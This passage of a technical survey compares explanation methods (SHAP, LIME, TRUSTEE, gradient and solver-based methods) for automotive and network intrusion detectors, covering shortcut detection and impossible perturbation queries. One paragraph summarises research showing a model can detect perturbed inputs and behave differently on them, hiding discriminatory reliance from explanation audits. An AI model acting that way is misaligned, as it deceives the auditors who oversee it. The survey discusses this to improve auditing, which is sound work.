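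The detector caught more than 99% of the windows with flooding or attacks through UDS, a protocol that workshops use to diagnose and update ECUs. It caught 93% of those with replay, 68% with fuzzing and 33% with spoofing. It caught only 11% of those with masquerade attacks, in which the attacker cut into a bus and altered messages on their way to the gateway.

Fu used a gradient-based version of SHAP to explain single windows, with 200 normal windows as background. For one replay window, the detector's score rose from a baseline of −6.9 to 2.5, and the time since the last message with the same identifier contributed +8.3. For a fuzzing window, many data and identifier bytes each contributed a little.

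Two masquerade windows were missed for different reasons. One had an attack probability of 0.782, just below the alarm threshold of 0.785, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. The other scored −7.2, lower than the average normal window, and no feature pointed strongly towards an attack. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag most normal traffic.

### How TRUSTEE fits a tree to the whole detector

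SHAP explains one window at a time. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced TRUSTEE to describe a whole detector with one decision tree. It works with any detector and takes these steps:

1. Run the detector on a set of inputs and record its verdicts.
2. Train a decision tree on a random part of this set to predict the detector's verdicts instead of the true labels.
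3. Find inputs on which the tree and the detector disagree, and add them to the tree's training data with the detector's verdicts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the tree that agrees best with the detector.
5. Prune the tree to the few branches that handle the most inputs.
6. Repeat the whole process several times and choose the tree that agrees most with the others, so that the result depends less on the random samples.

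Both theses used TRUSTEE, which approximates a classifier with a decision tree. For the CAN-MIRGU classifier, the tree starts with the last data byte. A high value indicates flooding or fuzzing, because only those attacks set this byte to 255 in the recordings. The tree matched the classifier on 97.6% of verdicts. But about 98% of the test messages are normal, so labeling every message normal would match the classifier about as often, unless Tian and Wang used a more balanced sample. They also point out that the classifier is almost always right on this dataset, so the tree mainly describes patterns in the data.

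Fu's decision trees cannot take a sequence of 64 messages as input, so they use summaries of the window, such as each feature's mean and minimum. The full tree has 95 nodes and matched the detector on 95.4% of 10,000 test windows. The pruned tree only checks whether the shortest gap between two messages with the same identifier on the same bus is at most 3.41 ms, and it matched the detector on 96.1% of the windows.

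Always answering "normal" would have matched 89%, so the single question adds useful information. But the pruned tree reproduced only 66% of the detector's 1,096 alarms, and the full tree 79%. The results vary greatly between attacks:

| Type of recording | Alarms reproduced by the pruned tree | Alarms reproduced by the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 100% | 98% |
| Replay | 96% | 96% |
| UDS | 0% | 99% |
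| Fuzzing | 18% | 20% |
| Masquerade | 2% | 7% |

### Where SHAP and the tree agree

The full tree reproduces the UDS alarms by classifying a window as an attack if it has no short gap but contains at least one message from bus 9. Of the 147 test windows that matched this rule, 140 were UDS attacks. Being sent on bus 9 does not make a message malicious, so the rule looks like a shortcut. A detector that relies on it might raise an alarm whenever a workshop sends legitimate messages on that bus.

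The rule could have been an accident of how TRUSTEE built the tree, so Fu applied SHAP to the windows at the end of each main branch. The bus 9 feature ranked first of 82 for the UDS windows, but 73rd for windows that the tree flagged because of a short gap. For those windows, the time since the last message with the same identifier ranked first. Both SHAP and TRUSTEE indicate that the detector uses different signs for different attacks.

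SHAP and the full tree conflict on fuzzing. SHAP attributes the alarm to a combination of many bytes, but even the full tree misses 80% of the detector's fuzzing alarms. The summaries don't include which byte values occurred together in one message, so the tree probably cannot reproduce what the detector learned. SHAP also ranked the message format, ordinary CAN or CAN FD, second across 500 attack windows, while the full tree never uses it, though payload length may give the tree similar information.

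The pruned tree also treats every gap shorter than a single cut-off as an attack. In the missed masquerade window with the very low score, the time feature was shorter than average, yet according to SHAP it pushed the score towards normal. The detector's use of timing depends on the rest of the window, which the tree's rule ignores.

### How to confirm the bus 9 shortcut

Agreement between SHAP and TRUSTEE doesn't prove that a detector relies on a shortcut. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a similar case on an ordinary computer network. TRUSTEE flagged the time-to-live value, a counter in every internet packet, and SHAP and LIME ranked it first for all 100 inputs tested. The paper calls this agreement necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shortcut. The researchers then checked the network and found that almost all the computers producing normal traffic used the same value because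 of how the network was built.

Fu did not test the bus 9 rule by changing the data or the training, and left retraining without the bus 9 feature to future work. A quicker test would be to change only the bus number in the 140 UDS windows and run the detector again. If the alarms disappeared, that would show that the detector depends on the bus number. If they remained, the detector could still be using the shortcut, because the identifiers on bus 9 may indicate the bus just as well. Running the detector on a recording of normal diagnostic work on bus 9 would be a more direct test.

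CarDS may have other artefacts. Hellemans and colleagues modified the attack data before publication so that nobody could replay it on a real car. A detector that relies on particular data bytes may therefore have learned the modified values. Jacobs and colleagues note that one confirmed shortcut shows that a detector cannot be trusted, but a detector may still be untrustworthy even if no shortcut is found.

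All of this work took place offline, on recorded traffic. Neither thesis reports how long SHAP, LIME or TRUSTEE took, but runtime hardly matters for this purpose. An engineer can spend days looking for shortcuts before the detector goes into a vehicle, and the search doesn't slow the detector on the road.

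## When explanation methods query impossible traffic

When SHAP and LIME alter an input, they usually change features without checking that the new values fit together, so many altered inputs describe traffic that no network could carry. Critics object that the explanations then depend on detector behaviour that never matters in use. The detector was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

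### A two-byte message with an eighth byte

Some detectors, such as KD-XVAE, read a frame's length code along with eight data bytes. Suppose the software fills the missing bytes of shorter frames with zeros, a forged frame has eight data bytes ending in 255, and SHAP's background set is a single genuine frame with two data bytes. To find the effect of the last byte alone, KernelSHAP combines the forged frame's last byte with the background frame's length. This produces a frame with a length of two bytes but an eighth byte of 255, which cannot exist.

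The table shows invented outputs for two detectors and leaves out the other bytes:

| Length | Last byte | Possible on a CAN bus? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 255 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 255 | No | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The detectors agree on every message that a bus can carry, but their SHAP values differ. For detector A, SHAP assigns 0.45 to the length and 0.45 to the last byte. For detector B, it assigns 0 to the length and 0.90 to the last byte. This difference comes entirely from the detectors' outputs on the impossible message.

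Checksums cause the same problem. If a detector's input included the checksum at the end of each frame, changing a data byte without recalculating the checksum would create a frame that CAN controllers discard. But some messages, such as the Hyundai's wheel speeds, also have a check value among their data bytes, which the controller does not verify. An attacker who doesn't know the formula may well send a wrong check value, so the detector's response to one matters.

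### How many queries break the rules

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) counted rule violations in altered census records, not network traffic. Adding random noise to five numerical features produced impossible records in 73% of cases, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. When both are zero, as they often are, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of cases. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.

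CAN windows have similar features, such as the number of messages with identifier 000h. This count is normally zero, so the same kind of noise would often make it negative. LIME's default setting avoids negative counts by drawing values from ranges in the training data, but it still draws each feature separately.

In a second test, Burger turned off LIME's ranges and used six features, only two of them numerical. Only 0.2% of LIME's altered records then broke a physical rule, but a separate check flagged 36% of them as unlike the real data, compared with 10% of genuine records. In 90% of cases, the top feature differed from the one LIME found using complete records of similar people. Drawing a second set of such records changed the top feature in only 8% of cases. The two sampling methods differ in several ways, so unrealistic combinations may not explain the whole difference.

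### Models that mislead both methods

A developer could exploit this weakness. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that altered inputs are easy to distinguish from real ones. A model can therefore behave one way on real inputs and another on altered ones, and LIME and SHAP will mostly describe its behaviour on the altered ones. In the paper's tests, classifiers judged real people only by race or gender, but the explanations pointed to harmless features.

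A carmaker that buys a detector therefore can't rely on SHAP or LIME alone to rule out a shortcut. This is true even if the supplier doesn't mean to deceive anyone, since detectors A and B could differ by accident.

Many tests of explanation quality have the same weakness because they also alter features and rerun the model. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a test called AXE that uses only real records. For each explained record, AXE finds the records most similar in the explanation's top features and checks whether the model's verdicts on them predict its verdict on the explained record. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected every manipulated explanation. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) suggests instead adjusting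 the model so that its probabilities are more reliable on altered inputs.

### The rule-valid set

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, try to keep the queries themselves within the rules of the network. They define the rule-valid set as

V = { x : r(x) = 1 for every rule r }

where r(x) is 1 if the input x obeys rule r and 0 if it does not. There are four kinds of rule. The CAN examples in the table are additions, since the study covers only ordinary computer networks:

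| Kind of rule | Example from computer networks | Possible CAN equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A packet count is never negative | The data length is between 0 and 8 |
| Order | The longest packet is at least as long as the average one | The mean interval is between the shortest and the longest |
| Gate | Flags that exist only in TCP are zero for other protocols | Bytes beyond the data length are zero |
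| Derived | The range of packet lengths is the maximum minus the minimum | The frame checksum matches the other fields |

An input that obeys these rules can still be unrealistic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues enforce only the rules, but they distinguish rule-valid inputs from those that resemble recorded data and from "reconstructable" ones, which a real packet recording could produce.

### The invariance theorem

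Suppose a method E explains input x for detector f, and ω stands for its random draws. Let Q(f, x, ω) be the set of all inputs on which it queries the detector. The theorem says that if

Q(f, x, ω) ⊆ V

and a second detector g gives the same replies as f to all queries within V, then

E(f, x, ω) = E(g, x, ω)

In words, if a method makes only valid queries, two detectors that behave identically on valid traffic get identical explanations.

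The proof follows the queries one by one. Both runs start with the same input and the same random draws, so they make the same first query. That query is valid, so both detectors give the same reply. The second query depends only on the input, the random draws and the first reply, so it is the same in both runs. The same reasoning applies to each later query until the method stops, so both runs receive the same replies and produce the same explanation.

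Conversely, if the detector's output on a single invalid query can change the explanation, then its behaviour on valid traffic is not enough to determine the explanation. Detectors A and B are an example.

For methods that sample randomly, the theorem also implies that, with the same random draws, the probability that the two explanations differ is at most the probability that a run contains an invalid query. This limit is useful only if invalid queries are extremely rare. If each query has a 0.2% chance of being invalid, a LIME run with 5,000 queries will almost certainly include at least one, so the limit is close to 100%. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often queries were invalid in their experiments.

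The theorem does not show that an explanation is correct. A program that always named data byte 3 would satisfy it too.

The condition on the replies is also stricter for methods that use gradients, because a gradient at a valid message can depend on what the detector would output for an impossible one. Suppose v is a byte beyond the data length, so it is zero in every valid message. A detector that outputs 0 and one that outputs v agree on all valid traffic, but their gradients with respect to v are 0 and 1.

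### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain neural networks by comparing the input with a reference input. Both use the network's internal calculations and do not need thousands of random queries.

Integrated Gradients, which Tian and Wang also used, adds up the gradients on a straight line from the reference b to the input x. For feature i, this gives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

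where t is the fraction of the way from b to x. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, according to Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the reference and on the input and compares each neuron's activity. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's change among the inputs that caused it. Vascotto and colleagues point out that this takes only one forward and one backward pass.

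Consider a single neuron that outputs max(0, 2a + b − 1), where a is 1 for a short interval and b is 1 for an unusual byte. The reference has a = b = 0 and the flagged message has a = b = 1, so the output rises from 0 to 2:

- With Integrated Gradients, the gradient is zero for the first third of the path, while 2a + b − 1 is still negative. It is then 2 for a and 1 for b over the remaining two thirds, so the attributions are 1.33 and 0.67.
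- With DeepLIFT, the expression in the brackets rises by 3, of which a contributes 2 and b contributes 1. The output rises by only 2, so DeepLIFT multiplies each contribution by 2/3, which again gives 1.33 and 0.67.

In larger networks, the two methods can give different results. Integrated Gradients can also query the network with impossible inputs. In this example, a and b are both 0.5 halfway along the path, which is impossible because an interval is either short or not.

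### The rule-respecting versions

For LIME, El-Mahmoud and colleagues replace the sampling and leave the rest unchanged:

1. Draw a protocol, such as TCP, according to its frequency in the training data.
2. Draw the other categories from training records with that protocol, and add random noise to the numerical features.
3. Repair the result by correcting values outside their permitted range, restoring the order of statistics, setting inactive fields to zero and recalculating derived fields.
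4. Run the detector on the repaired record and fit LIME's usual linear model.

For SHAP, the background set contains only benign records. KernelSHAP repairs each mixture of actual and background values before it queries the detector. TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP use the same background but make no repairs.

The study's standard versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use a vector of zeros as the reference. The modified versions use the real training record whose score is closest to the detector's decision threshold. The modified Integrated Gradients also changes only the numerical features gradually. It switches the categorical features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. The new reference is the only change to DeepLIFT.

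Only LIME and KernelSHAP check their queries against the rules for valid traffic. Integrated Gradients can still query points that break the rules, even when both endpoints of its path are valid. Suppose the reference is a 40 ms window of 80 messages at a mean interval of 0.50 ms, and the flagged window has 160 messages at 0.25 ms. The halfway point has 120 messages at 0.375 ms, which would take 44.6 ms and so would not fit in the 40 ms window.

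The explanation also depends on how a program repairs an impossible message. In the earlier example, the program can repair the two-byte message by setting the last byte to 0, and SHAP then assigns 0.45 to each feature for both detectors. If the program instead raises the length to 8, SHAP assigns 0 to the length and 0.90 to the byte, again for both. Either repair removes the disagreement between the detectors.

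### LIME before and after

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested three types of detector on four public datasets of ordinary computer-network traffic. They measured repeatability as the overlap between the lists of top features from repeated runs, where 1 means identical lists. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked features with average values and calculated how closely the drop in the detector's score matched the size of the attributions. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means that features with larger attributions tended to affect the score less.

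| Dataset | Detector | Repeatability, standard | Repeatability, rule-respecting | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, rule-respecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Neural network | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Neural network | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Random forest | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
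| CIC-IDS-2017 | XGBoost | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

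Standard LIME was perfectly repeatable in six cases and had an average repeatability of 0.31 in the other six. The rule-respecting version averaged about the same in both groups, at 0.575 and 0.58 respectively.

A perfect score is surprising for a method that samples at random, especially when the same method reaches at most 0.52 on the other two datasets. Using a fixed random seed for only two of the datasets would produce this pattern, but the researchers do not report their seeds. The new version both changes the sampling and adds the repair, so the comparison does not show which made the difference.

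The faithfulness score changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four with neural networks. In four of the five it went from positive to negative. A security team could therefore reach opposite conclusions about LIME depending on which altered records it used.

Rule-respecting LIME also did poorly in a separate check. For each attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the researchers listed six to eight features that should be relevant. On average, the method's top 15 features included only 6% of them, while the best methods for individual attacks included 40% to 63%.

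### What the rule-respecting versions cost

The following are average times per explanation in milliseconds. They come from computer-network data on unspecified hardware, not from a vehicle:

| Detector | Method | Standard | Rule-respecting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | SHAP | 65.1 | 828.8 | 13 times |
| Neural network | LIME | 92.2 | 1,690.6 | 18 times |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.7 | 54.6 | 78 times |
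| Neural network | DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 6.7 | 670 times |
| Random forest | SHAP | 13.9 | 248.5 | 18 times |
| Random forest | LIME | 127.3 | 1,738.0 | 14 times |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.1 | 1,990.7 | 20,000 times |
| XGBoost | LIME | 123.4 | 1,737.4 | 14 times |

DeepLIFT is the only rule-respecting version that would fit within the 10 ms available for an automatic response, and it would leave 3.3 ms for detection. A remote operator could wait for any of the rule-respecting versions.

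The very large increase in runtime for XGBoost probably has little to do with checking rules. The standard time of 0.1 ms is typical of TreeSHAP, and according to the paper, the rule-respecting TreeSHAP does not repair its queries. It does use a background set, which can slow TreeSHAP considerably if the set is large, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report its size. They also do not say which version of SHAP they used for each detector, so readers can't tell which SHAP results come from repaired queries.

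The increase in DeepLIFT's runtime may be avoidable. Its calculation stays the same, so finding the reference record probably takes most of the extra time. That record depends on the class and the detector, not on the individual alarm, so a manufacturer could choose it in advance and store it in the vehicle.

### Which method ranks first

For the neural network, SHAP ranked first and LIME last in average faithfulness in both the standard and the rule-respecting versions. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT swapped second and third place between the two versions.

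The order was quite different in a study of security alerts at Tallinn University of Technology. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, trained an LSTM to sort groups of alerts into important and irrelevant ones, then compared the standard versions of the four methods on 2,000 cases. The table shows the faithfulness scores from both studies:

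| Method | Four datasets, standard | Four datasets, rule-respecting | Security alerts, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 |

The alert study replaced random groups of features instead of the top-ranked ones, so only its ranking of the methods is comparable. DeepLIFT came first by a wide margin. Its lead over SHAP is puzzling because the study used Deep SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. The choice of reference inputs may explain much of the gap.

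DeepLIFT's explanations also best matched the choices of the university's security analysts, who had named five features that matter for judging an alert. The features it ranked highest included 68% of these on average, compared with 53% for LIME, 47% for SHAP and 34% for Integrated Gradients. This suggests analysts would find DeepLIFT's explanations plausible, but the LSTM might rely on other features.

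A more basic problem is that faithfulness scores depend on how the test removes a feature. Suppose a detector's score is 5a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 0.5 and setting b to zero lowers it by 0.9, so b seems more important. If the test instead adds 0.5 to each feature in turn, the score rises by 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a seems more important.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that this affects even linear models like this one. Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible score when the test replaces features with zeros, but the plain gradient is among the best when the test adds random noise. In their experiments on images, the ranking of more than 15 methods also changed with the replacement used.

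Replacing features with average values can itself create impossible records, such as one whose protocol is 80% TCP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the invariance theorem also applies to the scoring. Their negative scores for LIME may therefore mean either that the explanations are poor or that they describe valid traffic correctly but were tested on impossible records.

### Explanations under attack

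Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared SHAP and LIME on traffic from internet-connected devices, such as cameras and sensors. They used DeepFool, a program that looks for the smallest change to an input that reverses the detector's verdict, and measured how many of the top ten features stayed the same:

| Dataset | Features | SHAP | LIME | Expected by chance |
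|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 80% | 85% | 16% |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 32% | 43% | 9% |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 45% | 85% | 53% |

The last column shows the average overlap between two random lists of ten. SHAP's overlap on BoT-IoT is lower than that. LIME's figures for Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT are identical, including the confidence intervals, which may be a copying error.

LIME's lists were more stable, but a faithful explanation may have to change when the verdict changes. SHAP's top features were also more often the ones DeepFool had altered.

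In another test, Munilla and Khammas added an unrelated feature to the data before training. After the attack, LIME ranked this feature at the top, while SHAP mostly ranked it lower. They interpret this as a failure of LIME, but they do not show whether the detectors had learned to use the feature. If the detectors had, LIME could have been right.

DeepFool changes features without regard to network rules, so some of its altered inputs may be impossible too. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that a similar, simple attack reversed 64% of a neural network's correct verdicts, but only 52% after they repaired the altered records.

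They also compared the explanations before the attack with those after attack and repair, using a similarity scale where 1 means that the attributions point in the same direction. The rule-respecting version raised similarity from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 for Integrated Gradients, but lowered it from 0.22 to 0.12 for SHAP and from 0.15 to 0.13 for LIME. Respecting the rules therefore does not make every method more stable, and the improvement for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients may come mainly from their new reference record.

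### Is behaviour on impossible traffic part of the detector?

Some researchers reply that an explanation should cover everything the detector computes, even for impossible inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) summarises the two positions for SHAP. Changing features independently is "true to the model" because only features the model uses receive credit, while choosing values that fit the remaining features is "true to the data" because it preserves the correlations between features.

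Sarpong and Commey cite prominent supporters of both choices. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent changes for almost all purposes. Aas and colleagues object that these changes test the model at points where there is no data and can give implausibly large values to strongly correlated features. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that respecting the correlations can credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application.

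Repair can cause a similar error. Suppose a detector reads a message's data bytes and its check value but relies only on the check value. If KernelSHAP recalculates the check value from the data bytes before every query, it overwrites the original, so including the check value as a feature never changes the detector's output. The check value then gets a SHAP value of zero, and the data bytes share all the credit. Without repair, the check value correctly gets all of it. An engineer looking for shortcuts would need to run KernelSHAP without repair.

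Repair could even hide an attack. The theorem assumes that the flagged input obeys the rules, but an attacker may have sent a wrong check value. The program would correct that value in every query, so the detector would no longer react to the forgery that the explanation method was supposed to explain.

On a CAN bus, the rules should therefore cover only constraints that an attacker cannot violate. A message cannot contain bytes beyond its stated length, and the intervals in a 40 ms window cannot add up to more than 40 ms. The rules should leave out checksums inside the data, message counters and plausible signal ranges, because forged messages can violate all of them.

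El-Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to this requirement with their definition of reconstructable inputs, but they leave testing for such inputs to future work. A program could generate these inputs by altering recorded messages and recalculating the features, as suggested earlier for counterfactuals. LIME and SHAP would then measure the effect of changing a message. Because one message can alter several features at once, they could no longer attribute the alarm to each feature separately.

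## Checking SHAP and LIME against provable explanations

Most of the faithfulness tests described so far alter features and rerun the detector, so their results depend on how each test alters the features. A logic-based explanation avoids this problem. It is a set of feature values that guarantees the detector's verdict, whatever values the other features take. A program called a solver proves this from the detector's internal structure instead of sampling altered inputs.

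A set E of features explains the verdict f(v) on an input v if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then f(x) = f(v)

The set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. The same input can have several minimal sets of different sizes, and the smallest is a minimum explanation.

### Finding the set on a small decision tree

Suppose a decision tree raises the alarm for any message with identifier 000h. For other identifiers, it raises the alarm only if the interval since the last message is under 1 ms and a data byte is above 200. A flooding message has identifier 000h, an interval of 0.3 ms and a data byte of 0. The solver starts with all three values fixed and tries to release them one at a time:

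1. It releases the byte. Every message with this identifier and interval still raises the alarm, so the explanation doesn't need the byte.
2. It releases the interval too. Every message with identifier 000h still raises the alarm, so the explanation doesn't need the interval either.
3. It releases the identifier. Some messages now pass as normal, so the identifier has to stay.

The explanation is "identifier 000h". This procedure, known as a deletion filter, needs one check per feature.

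If the byte were 255, the order of release would matter. Releasing the byte and the interval first would again leave only the identifier. Releasing the identifier first would leave the interval and the byte, which together also guarantee the alarm. Both sets are minimal, but only the identifier is a minimum explanation.

### How an irrelevant feature gets a Shapley value

In this approach, a feature is irrelevant to a verdict if no minimal set contains it. For the flooding message with a byte of 0, the interval and the byte are both irrelevant, but SHAP gives both nonzero values. If each of the tree's three tests succeeds for half of all messages, independently of the others, the baseline is 0.625. The Shapley values are 0.42 for the identifier, 0.04 for the interval and −0.08 for the byte. The interval's value is positive because, when the identifier is unknown, a short interval raises the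 average output from 0.625 to 0.75.

Shapley values can even rank an irrelevant feature first. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a tree with four yes/no features that outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0, and the last three zeros guarantee this whatever the first feature is. Yet the first feature has a Shapley value of 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 of each of the others.

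They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value in 99.7% of the functions, outranked a relevant feature in 62%, and had the largest value of all in 1.9%. Counted by input instead of by function, the last two problems occurred in 10% and 0.16% of cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for any number of yes/no features.

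### XReason+ on computer-network attacks

In *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) compared SHAP and LIME with provable explanations on CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of ordinary computer-network traffic. Their tool, XReason+, translates a LightGBM detector into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. They used a reduced version of the dataset with 18 features and 8,853 test records. The detector scored between 90% and 93% on the usual accuracy measures.

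They gave every feature in the provable explanation rank 1 and all the others the next rank, then compared this ranking with those from SHAP and LIME. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order:

| | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest | Same result in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.14 | −0.28 | 0.59 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.18 | −0.70 | 0.72 | 0% |

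XReason+ also gave the same result in both runs. SHAP's perfect repeatability would be expected from TreeSHAP, which uses no random samples. LIME's 0% means that its results changed every time, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

The two-level ranking keeps the correlation below 1. With 18 features, a SHAP ranking that put every feature of the provable explanation first would score at most 0.87, and only 0.65 if the explanation had three features. The average correlation of 0.14 is far lower, and means that features in the explanation ranked only about one or two places above the rest on average, compared with nine for a perfect match.

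The comparison also uses just one minimal explanation per record, and another might match SHAP better. In *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023) found up to 576,834 minimal explanations for a single prediction. In one example, a detector classified an Android app as malware. One minimal explanation listed five permissions the app requested. The minimum explanation listed only two, neither of which was among the five.

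In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) propose a finer ranking, which scores each feature by the share of all minimal explanations that contain it. They also define a version that gives more weight to features in short explanations. For the flooding message with a byte of 255, the weighted scores are 0.50 for the identifier and 0.25 each for the interval and the byte. The Shapley values are 0.21, 0.08 and 0.08, which give the same order.

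XReason+ also uses its explanations to detect manipulated records, by checking whether the features in a record's explanation, and their values, are typical of the predicted class. Jemaa and colleagues altered the test records and reversed the detector's verdict on 2,821 of them. XReason+ recognised 61% of these. They do not report how many unaltered records XReason+ flagged, so it is unclear how useful this check would be in practice.

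### Is SHAP wrong, or does it answer a different question?

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explaining models. Their four-feature tree supports this if the reader wants to know which feature to change or inspect. SHAP ranks the first feature highest, but changing it has no effect on the verdict, while changing any one of the other three reverses it. An automatic response that acted on this ranking would therefore target the wrong feature.

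In SHAP's defence, it measures how the output differs from an average. Knowing that the first feature is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, and the other three features then bring the output down to 0. The first feature's positive value therefore means that it pushed the output away from the verdict of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this argument because the feature neither produces the verdict nor helps to change it.

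SHAP's result here is consistent with its own definition of an irrelevant feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* explains that the version of Shapley values that changes features independently guarantees a value of zero only for a feature that never changes the output, whatever the input. The first feature changes the output for some other inputs. SHAP and XReason+ define an irrelevant feature differently, and Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that researchers should not benchmark importance methods against each other unless the methods share a definition.

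The low correlations therefore show that a SHAP ranking is poor evidence that its top features were enough to cause the alarm, but they don't prove that SHAP miscalculated anything. A solver could test whether the top five features were enough by fixing their values and searching for an input with the opposite verdict. Jemaa and colleagues do not report such a test.

### SHAP and VoTE-XAI on 5G alarms

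Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, the solver that Törnblom and colleagues developed. They used three datasets of attacks on mobile networks. 5G-NIDD covers flooding and port scans, MSA covers attacks on the signalling between phones and the network, and PFCP covers floods of session-control messages inside the 5G core. For each dataset, they trained an XGBoost detector with 100 trees of depth up to 10. Apart from a separate look at the 37 false alarms on 5G-NIDD, they explained only correct alarms:

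| | 5G-NIDD | MSA | PFCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | 92 | 478 | 83 |
| Features per SHAP explanation | 20–25 | 59–90 | 16–20 |
| Features per VoTE-XAI explanation | 6–15 | 27–41 | 4–6 |
| Average time, SHAP | 32 ms | 34 ms | 30 ms |
| Average time, VoTE-XAI | 2 ms | 1.7 ms | 1 ms |

The SHAP explanations are longer partly because the study counted every feature with a positive value, however small. An analyst would normally see only the top few. The 4 to 6 features from VoTE-XAI are enough to determine the verdict, but a shortened SHAP list is not guaranteed to be.

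Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also conclude that VoTE-XAI is more stable within an attack class, but they measured stability differently for the two methods. For SHAP, they looked at how much a feature's SHAP value varied between alarms, and for VoTE-XAI, at how often a feature appeared in the minimal explanations. In one type of flood, the SHAP value of the mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28, which they count as unstable. But the value was positive for every alarm, so it would be perfectly stable by the measure they used for VoTE-XAI.

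### Features that SHAP missed

All of SHAP's top features also appeared in VoTE-XAI's explanations, but VoTE-XAI's explanations also included features that SHAP did not rank highly. On 5G-NIDD, a time-to-live value from the destination appeared in 83% to 99% of the minimal explanations for several attacks, but its average SHAP value was zero for most of those attacks. The study ignored negative SHAP values, so the feature may have pushed the output towards normal in some of these cases.

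Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that SHAP overlooks important signs of an attack, but one of their results points to a different interpretation. A feature that marks ping requests appeared in 96% of the minimal explanations for floods of web requests, but in at most about 10% of those for floods of pings, so it is unlikely to be a sign of the attack. More likely, the detector would change its verdict on a web flood if the same record were marked as a ping, and the proof has to rule that out.

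A feature can be essential to a proof and still have almost no SHAP value if most background records have the same value for that feature, as with the Location feature in the LIME section. For example, suppose a detector flags every record except pings, which make up 1% of traffic. The whole provable explanation for an alarm is "not a ping", but that feature has a SHAP value of only 0.01.

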